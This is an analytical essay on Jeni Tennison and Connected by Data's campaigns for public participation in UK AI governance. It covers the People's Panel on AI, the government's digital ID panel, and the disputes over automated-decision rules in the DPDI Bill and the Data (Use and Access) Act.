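A panel of 11 people cannot represent a whole country. If 5% of the population share a characteristic that the organisers did not select for, a random group of 11 has a 57% chance of including none of them. This panel was not fully random either, because its members had all joined a list and then volunteered, and none came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The organisers accept that "no one group can speak for the entire public". Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that surveys capture the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation lets people work through trade-offs. That is a good defence of small panels as a source of ideas and reasons, but it does not justify citing the recommendations as what the British public wants.

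A group this small is also easy to steer. The panel heard from several sides, including a large AI company and the government. But Mozilla, its main funder, had signed the open letter and supplied the expert for the first day's closing discussion, and Connected by Data had helped to coordinate the letter. The panel's instructions may have influenced it more than its speakers did. The organisers had asked members to envision how people might take part in decisions about AI, so their recommendation of more participation is unsurprising. That request had less influence on their proposals for a training tax and a flight recorder.

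The panel was deliberative and participatory in Tennison's sense, but not powerful, because no public body had commissioned it and so none had to respond. When the organisers reviewed the project in March 2024, they listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as a remaining challenge.

### Summits or local discussions

In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), the organisers ask hosts of future summits to run a similar panel alongside them, sponsors to pay for it and decision-makers to use the results. A summit gives the public something definite to review, and a panel costs little compared with the event. They also argue that six weeks is fast enough to keep up with the technology.

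They concede that such panels would give the public a voice but might not make them decision-makers, which is less than the panel asked for. Members also wanted the conversation to continue, but the organisers had planned for one week. Members kept meeting monthly on Zoom, and two opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023, but Connected by Data committed staff time only until the end of March 2024. A later report, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, comes closer to the panel's wishes by calling for a permanent citizens' assembly.

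Tennison and Davies prefer small local discussions to a single global process, and they give examples of how much the details matter. They suggest that residents might accept software that sends patrols to streets with many recent burglaries, but not software that increases stop-and-search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. People may welcome a chatbot that helps with a broadband fault but not one that replaces mental health care. Unions, school governing boards and patient associations already know how to bring their members together, and they can campaign if an organisation ignores the result of their discussions.

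But local discussions, however many were held, would not amount to the global body that the panel put first on its list. The organisers described decisions taken outside the UK as an unsolved problem.

### What followed, 2024 to 2026

The People's Panel led directly to one further commission. Public Voices in AI, a research project that ran from April 2024 to March 2025, hired Connected by Data to run an advisory panel of six people with experience of public engagement on AI. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the six advised researchers on survey questions and on communities the research might miss. In November 2024 they also commented on early design ideas from officials setting up the government's new digital centre. Connected by Data credits the advisory panel with "tangible improvements" to the research, but not with any change to the government's plans.

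Tennison made the argument on 14 October 2025 in evidence to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The government had just announced a mandatory digital ID, and she told MPs that she was no expert on it. According to the House of Commons transcript, she was most worried about a central record of every identity check, which the think tank Labour Together had included in an earlier proposal, because it could reveal a great deal about how people live. She urged the committee to ask who would have access to such data and whether the people most concerned about the scheme could shape it.

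She also gave ministers a self-interested reason to involve the public. People who feel they have no control over a technology tend to resist it, she said, while those who have had a say are more likely to adopt it and will make it better suited to its task. She thought the government was generally not doing this work, though she praised "pockets" of it at the Department for Education, the Home Office and the health service. Her appeal to self-interest differs from her usual argument about who has the right to decide, and it is riskier to rely on, because a minister who consults people only to increase take-up has no reason to listen if they reject the technology altogether.

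The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* in June 2026. The report's summary lists money, skilled people, data security and delivery as the four building blocks of digital government, but not public participation.

By then the government was running a much larger panel of its own. According to the UK government's *People's Panel on Digital ID* (2026), the Sortition Foundation would recruit up to 120 people from across the UK by writing to thousands of random households. The research company Ipsos ran seven workshops, and a minister put their cost at about £630,000 in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Proof of Identity* (2026). That is about £5,250 a person if every place was filled. Tennison was one of nine members of the oversight group. The UK government's *Oversight Group for People's Panel on Digital ID Terms of Reference* (2026) gave the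 group an advisory role and left the decisions to the government.

In Westminster Brief's *Digital ID*, the minister announcing this panel says it will build on Parliament's earlier citizens' assembly on net zero. The shared name is not evidence that the 2023 panel inspired this one.

The new panel improved on its predecessor, with ten times as many people, better recruitment and a formal place in a government consultation. But it still had no control over the outcome, as ministers promised only to weigh its conclusions alongside other responses. The workshops were due to finish on 21 June 2026, and a month later the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, cancelled digital ID. PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026) reports that he called this "reprioritisation" and wanted to spend the money on cutting household energy bills.

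Dunlop and Rutter (2026), in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, remark that the panel's members may feel their time was "rather wasted". They argue that the government developed the policy in secret and "patched on" consultation at the end. The panel could therefore discuss how digital ID should work only after ministers had committed to having one. In May, however, before the workshops were over, Think Digital Partners' *Government warned digital ID fiasco damaged public trust* (2026) reported that the Home Affairs Committee had backed repeating the approach.

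Meanwhile, Connected by Data was trying to reach the people who negotiate AI governance between countries. From 6 to 10 July 2026 it helped run a booth at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, where a coalition of non-profits and researchers promoted a "Citizens' Track" in the United Nations' discussions on AI. The idea is close to the panel's first recommendation.

Emily Macaulay describes the results in Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026). More than 12,000 people attended the summit, but most visitors to the exhibition were selling AI products, looking for jobs or working for charities. The government and UN representatives whom the coalition wanted to meet came past only occasionally. The booth produced some mailing list sign-ups and a handful of promising conversations. A few visitors misread "Citizens' Track" and thought the coalition was selling governments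 an AI tool for tracking people's citizenship status.

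## The campaigns on the UK data bills

No public body had to respond to the People's Panel. Tennison had wanted legal duties from the start, and she got a chance to campaign for them in July 2022, when the Conservative government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (DPDI) Bill. The bill would have loosened the data protection rules that Britain kept when it left the European Union. It lapsed in 2024, but the Labour government revived much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUA Act). Parliament accepted none of Tennison's main amendments, although the DUA Act kept one safeguard that the DPDI Bill would have abolished.

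### Data protection as AI law

Tennison treated the DPDI Bill as an AI bill because Britain had no other. Data protection law already governed decisions that software makes about people, such as whether to shortlist a job applicant. According to Freeguard, she said at an event in Parliament in December 2022 that the Bill was the place to make a difference in the short term because there was "no other current vehicle". A year later, in a briefing for the House of Lords, she called it "the only legislation of this Parliament with direct relevance to AI regulation".

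Tennison knew that data protection law was a poor fit for this purpose. According to Connected by Data's summary of the Lords debate, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said that data protection law covers AI to the extent that personal data is involved. Tennison complained that AI can affect people without using any data about them.

The government replaced the Bill with a revised "No. 2" version in March 2023, and Tennison gave evidence to a committee of MPs that May. In November, days before the Commons finished considering the Bill, ministers added about 240 amendments, including a power to look into benefit claimants' bank accounts. The Lords were still working through the Bill when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

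Meanwhile Connected by Data had described the regulation it wanted, in evidence to a Commons inquiry on AI governance in November 2022. It made three demands:

- Regulation must recognise AI's effects on groups, communities and economies, as well as on the individuals in each decision.
- The people and communities affected must have a right to participate in developing and governing AI systems.
- Someone must be able to enforce accountability, through transparency, complaints by representative organisations, and meaningful penalties and redress.

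The right of participation would work at two levels. In recruitment, for example, the public would help shape general rules for AI, and each employer would then consult its staff and prospective applicants about its own software. Directors would be accountable for AI decisions much as they are for company finances. Existing regulators would oversee their own sectors, and an independent body such as the National Audit Office would oversee the public sector.

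The evidence does not cover how anyone would enforce the right of participation, or what would happen if a developer went ahead with a system that the people consulted opposed. In her amendments to the DPDI Bill, Tennison narrowed the right to a duty on organisations to ask people for their views.

### Four disputes over the DPDI Bill

The Bill's best-known change was to the rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, barred organisations from leaving decisions with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to software unless the person consented, a contract required it or a law authorised it. The Bill would allow such decisions by default, provided organisations told the person, let them put their case and contest the result, and offered human review. It would keep the tighter limits only for "special category"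 data, such as health or ethnicity.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who appeared beside Tennison in May 2023, feared that the more permissive approach would lead to greater harm. Tennison focused on who held the new rights, and says in the transcript on Parallel Parliament that she is "not comfortable that they are directed to the right people". The rights belonged to data subjects, the people the data is about. She wanted to give them instead to "decision subjects", whom Tennison (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*, defines as "living individuals for whom a decision is a significant decision". Her amendment would have replaced the first term with the second throughout the clause.

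She also opposed a change to impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before they use data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Under the existing rule, they had to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". The Bill would have introduced a simpler assessment and removed that duty. Tennison objected that consultation matters most when people cannot opt out, for example at work or in essential public services. She wanted to restore the duty, delete "where appropriate", and extend it to everyone likely to be affected. She also wanted organisations to publish their assessments, with redactions to protect commercial or public interests.

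The dispute over collective harms was about the weighing of interests that the "legitimate interests" provision requires. The Bill would have created a list of "recognised" interests, such as preventing crime, that needed no weighing, and ministers could have added to it. In her first briefing on the Bill, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, Tennison (2022) asked Parliament to remove this power. She also wanted the public interest, including equality and the environment, to count on both sides of the ordinary weighing test. That would have made it harder to justify a profitable system that harmed a neighbourhood, but would also have given organisations a new reason to use data without consent. Organisations would still have done the weighing themselves, and the regulator would have checked it only afterwards.

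The last dispute was about who may complain. Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets countries allow organisations to bring complaints without acting for a named data subject, but Britain had chosen not to allow this. The Bill would have made organisations handle complaints from data subjects, but would not have changed that choice. Tennison objected that bias is hard to see in a single decision, so unions and consumer groups that can compare many decisions are best placed to detect it. She supported an amendment that would have required ministers to use an existing power, in section 190 of the Data Protection Act 2018, to let such groups complain on behalf of data subjects generally.

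### An electricity customer with no smart devices

Tennison gave MPs three invented cases to explain decision subjects. In one, an electricity company collects detailed consumption data from customers who have smart devices at home. Its software uses this data to change the hours when everyone gets a cheaper tariff. A customer without such devices sees her bills rise sharply because she cannot move her heating to the new hours.

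Tennison reads data protection law as giving this customer no rights over the decision, because the data behind it is about other people. The company would not have to tell the customer that software chose the hours, listen to her objections or have a person review the decision. Tennison accepts that consumer and equality law might protect the customer from unfair terms or discrimination, but those laws would not give her these rights. A lawyer might reply that the customer is a data subject because the company also holds her name and billing records, a dispute that Tennison's amendment would have settled.

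Tennison's amendments would have helped the customer at three stages. If the plan was high-risk, the company would have had to seek the views of customers like her before introducing it, and publish its assessment. Once the software had set the hours, the company would have had to tell her, hear her case and offer human review. If she was still dissatisfied, she could have complained to the company. Tennison also wanted a consumer group to be able to complain on behalf of everyone in the customer's position.

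Even so, the new rights would have applied only to "significant" decisions. Tennison defended this limit, telling MPs she did not want organisations to notify people of every automated decision. But it excludes harms that are central to her theory, those that are small for each person and large for a community, such as the traffic that satnavs send down residential streets. Her wording also still required the decision to rely at least partly on somebody's personal data, so decisions based only on satellite images or sensor readings would have stayed outside the law. Human review is an awkward remedy too, because the company can hardly change peak hours for one customer without changing them for all, and consultation before the decision suits this case much better.

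Another of her cases is less convincing. In it, a recruitment agency uses a model trained on volunteers' mental health data to predict from candidates' social media posts who will take long absences, and rejects those candidates. Tennison says the agency never uses special category data about the candidates. But John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the same committee that his office had fined a company for inferring people's health from their purchases. Existing law might therefore already protect the candidates.

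On 16 May 2023, two days after the date on Tennison's written evidence, the Labour MP Stephanie Peacock proposed giving decision subjects these rights. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) records that she moved the first of 24 linked amendments and cited Tennison. The idea reached the Commons debate eight months after it appeared in a campaign briefing, but it never became law.

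### The case for the Bill

Ministers argued that the inherited rules were holding back useful work. Whittingdale (2023), the minister in charge of the Bill in the Commons, blamed a "one-size-fits-all, top-down approach" for public confusion and promised flexible, risk-based rules. Camrose told peers that the Bill would bring £10.6 billion in economic benefits over ten years while maintaining high standards of protection.

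Bojana Bellamy, who leads the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, made the best case for the new approach to automated decisions. She told MPs that Article 22 was unrealistic when AI was making more and more decisions, and that people gain more from knowing about a decision, contesting it and getting human review than from a ban with exceptions. Tennison's theory partly supports this argument, because one of the exceptions was consent, and she had called individual consent "theatre". However, contesting a decision also requires individuals to have time and knowledge, so Bellamy's alternative has a similar weakness.

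Neil Ross of techUK said the Bill would give companies more certainty about when they could use data, for example to prevent fraud. Tennison doubted that businesses would gain much. She wrote that most small firms were already exempt from the most costly rules, and that large ones would have to support several regimes. She also warned that the EU might stop treating British data protection as adequate, which would make it harder to transfer data, but conceded that the changes might not pose an immediate threat. Edwards and several business witnesses thought the EU was very unlikely to withdraw that status.

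They also disagreed about subject access requests, which let people see the data an organisation holds about them. The Bill would have made it easier for organisations to refuse requests as "vexatious or excessive". Tennison said most of the government's forecast savings for business came from refusals, and suggested that publishing risk assessments would reduce suspicion and lead to fewer requests. Vivienne Artz, who chaired a financial services data committee, had told MPs earlier the same day that people were using requests as a cheap way to gather evidence before suing. Such requests cost companies money, but a worker who suspects that software dismissed them unfairly may have no other way to find out.

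Edwards shared some of Tennison's doubts about relying on individuals. He told MPs that the digital world was too complex for citizens to police alone, and he wanted a strong regulator to act on their behalf, which in Tennison's terms would be collective but not participatory.

### A duty to consult could become a box to tick

The most practical objection came from a colleague of Tennison's, who warned in Connected by Data's weeknotes for July 2022 that putting participation into law risked creating "yet-another-tick-box", where organisations would hold poor consultations to comply and nothing would change.

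The same colleague had just observed a public dialogue on health data that the NHS AI Lab was running, in which about 50 people met for 12 hours over four sessions. Few organisations would do this much for every high-risk use of data. Tennison's amendment set no standard for the quality of consultation and did not require anyone to act on the answers, so the easiest way to comply would have been a short survey. Publishing the assessments would have exposed some of the worst consultations, if unions, journalists or campaigners had time to read them.

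The colleague also admitted it was hard to write convincing stories of present harm from data. On debt, for example, the team started with targeted loan adverts, then found that the industry had already agreed not to take adverts from payday lenders. This may be why Tennison's examples for MPs were hypothetical, though she also had real cases, including the 2020 algorithm that graded English students partly on past exam results.

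### The Data (Use and Access) Act

The Labour government published its own bill on 23 October 2024. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, found that the bill kept many of its predecessor's provisions broadly unchanged, including recognised legitimate interests and the looser rules on automated decisions. But Labour dropped the plan to replace impact assessments, so organisations must still seek data subjects' views "where appropriate". It also dropped the wider power to refuse access requests as vexatious. Tennison had opposed both proposals, but so had many other groups, and there is no evidence that her briefings were decisive.

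Little is publicly recorded about Tennison's own part in this second campaign. Connected by Data supported amendments in the Lords against recognised legitimate interests and the new rules on automated decisions. In early 2025 Tennison was one of 14 signatories to a letter to the Commons committee on the bill. In *Data Use and Access Bill*, Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues (2025) wrote that people would lose the choice of whether software alone could make significant decisions about them. Individuals would have to find and challenge unfair decisions themselves, with no right to a personal explanation. Ministers could also weaken the safeguards later through secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely.

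The letter's best evidence came from abroad. Italy's data protection authority had ruled against Deliveroo over a system that allocated work to more than 8,000 riders. A Dutch court had found against Uber and Ola over automated dismissals and pay, in a case brought by British claimants. These rulings show that the old rules could protect workers when enforced. They are weaker evidence about Britain, because the signatories cited no comparable ruling there.

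This letter differs in emphasis from Tennison's 2023 evidence. It defends data subjects' existing rights but does not mention decision subjects, her most distinctive idea. That was probably sensible for a broad coalition facing a government with a large majority.

The Open Data Institute, Tennison's former employer, viewed the bill more favourably. It called the bill "a crucial step" towards unlocking the benefits of data, and asked for technology that would let people set their privacy preferences once and apply them everywhere. Such technology would make individual choice easier, whereas Tennison wants collective decisions to set the limits of individual choice.

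Some peers did propose collective rights. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, wanted the DUA Bill to recognise "data communities", organisations that would exercise people's data rights on their behalf. She had tabled a similar amendment to the DPDI Bill with the support of Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch. Jones had also proposed making ministers use their power over representative complaints. She then led the DUA Bill through the Lords for the government, but the Act contains neither measure.

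The Act replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. In evidence on the bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the main effect would be to remove the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where those decisions use special category data. For other data, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it gives the person affected information about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. Connected by Data had told MPs in 2022 that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" did not work as a protection. The rights still belong to data subjects, so the electricity customer is no better off.

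### A new review and a wider question

A year after the Act passed, the UK Government invited evidence in *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) on whether the rules need more guidance, targeted changes or "more fundamental reform". From 15 July to 9 September, it asked how organisations decide which decisions are significant, what they count as meaningful human involvement, how well the safeguards work, and what happens when people contest a decision.

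The review is another chance for Tennison to make her argument. It covers non-personal as well as personal data, and examines whether current definitions will suit future AI. But its questions about harm mostly concern "individuals", and none covers whether people should have rights over decisions made with other people's data. The review also starts from the aim of making Britain the fastest-adopting AI economy in the G7, so evidence of barriers to business may get more attention than evidence of missing rights.

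Tennison has since turned to uses of AI that these rules barely cover. In Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026), an essay dated 23 November, she describes complaining to a conference that had advertised her as a speaker without asking. She received a polite reply accepting responsibility, but she recognised the style as AI's and lost her trust in the organisers. She didn't much mind whether a person or a chatbot had booked her eye appointment, because she only wanted to complete a task. She is concerned about people who expect a relationship with a human, such as a prisoner dealing with a probation officer.

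An AI-written message is usually not a "significant decision", and a probation officer who reads and sends one is arguably involved anyway. Tennison notes that Britain has no norm or requirement for people to declare when they use AI to communicate, so recipients can't be sure whether AI wrote a message. She cites studies in which people rated AI replies more highly than human ones but still generally preferred to hear from a human. A duty to declare AI use would respect that preference but make some good replies less welcome. Tennison says the conference's apology might have mollified her if a person had written it.
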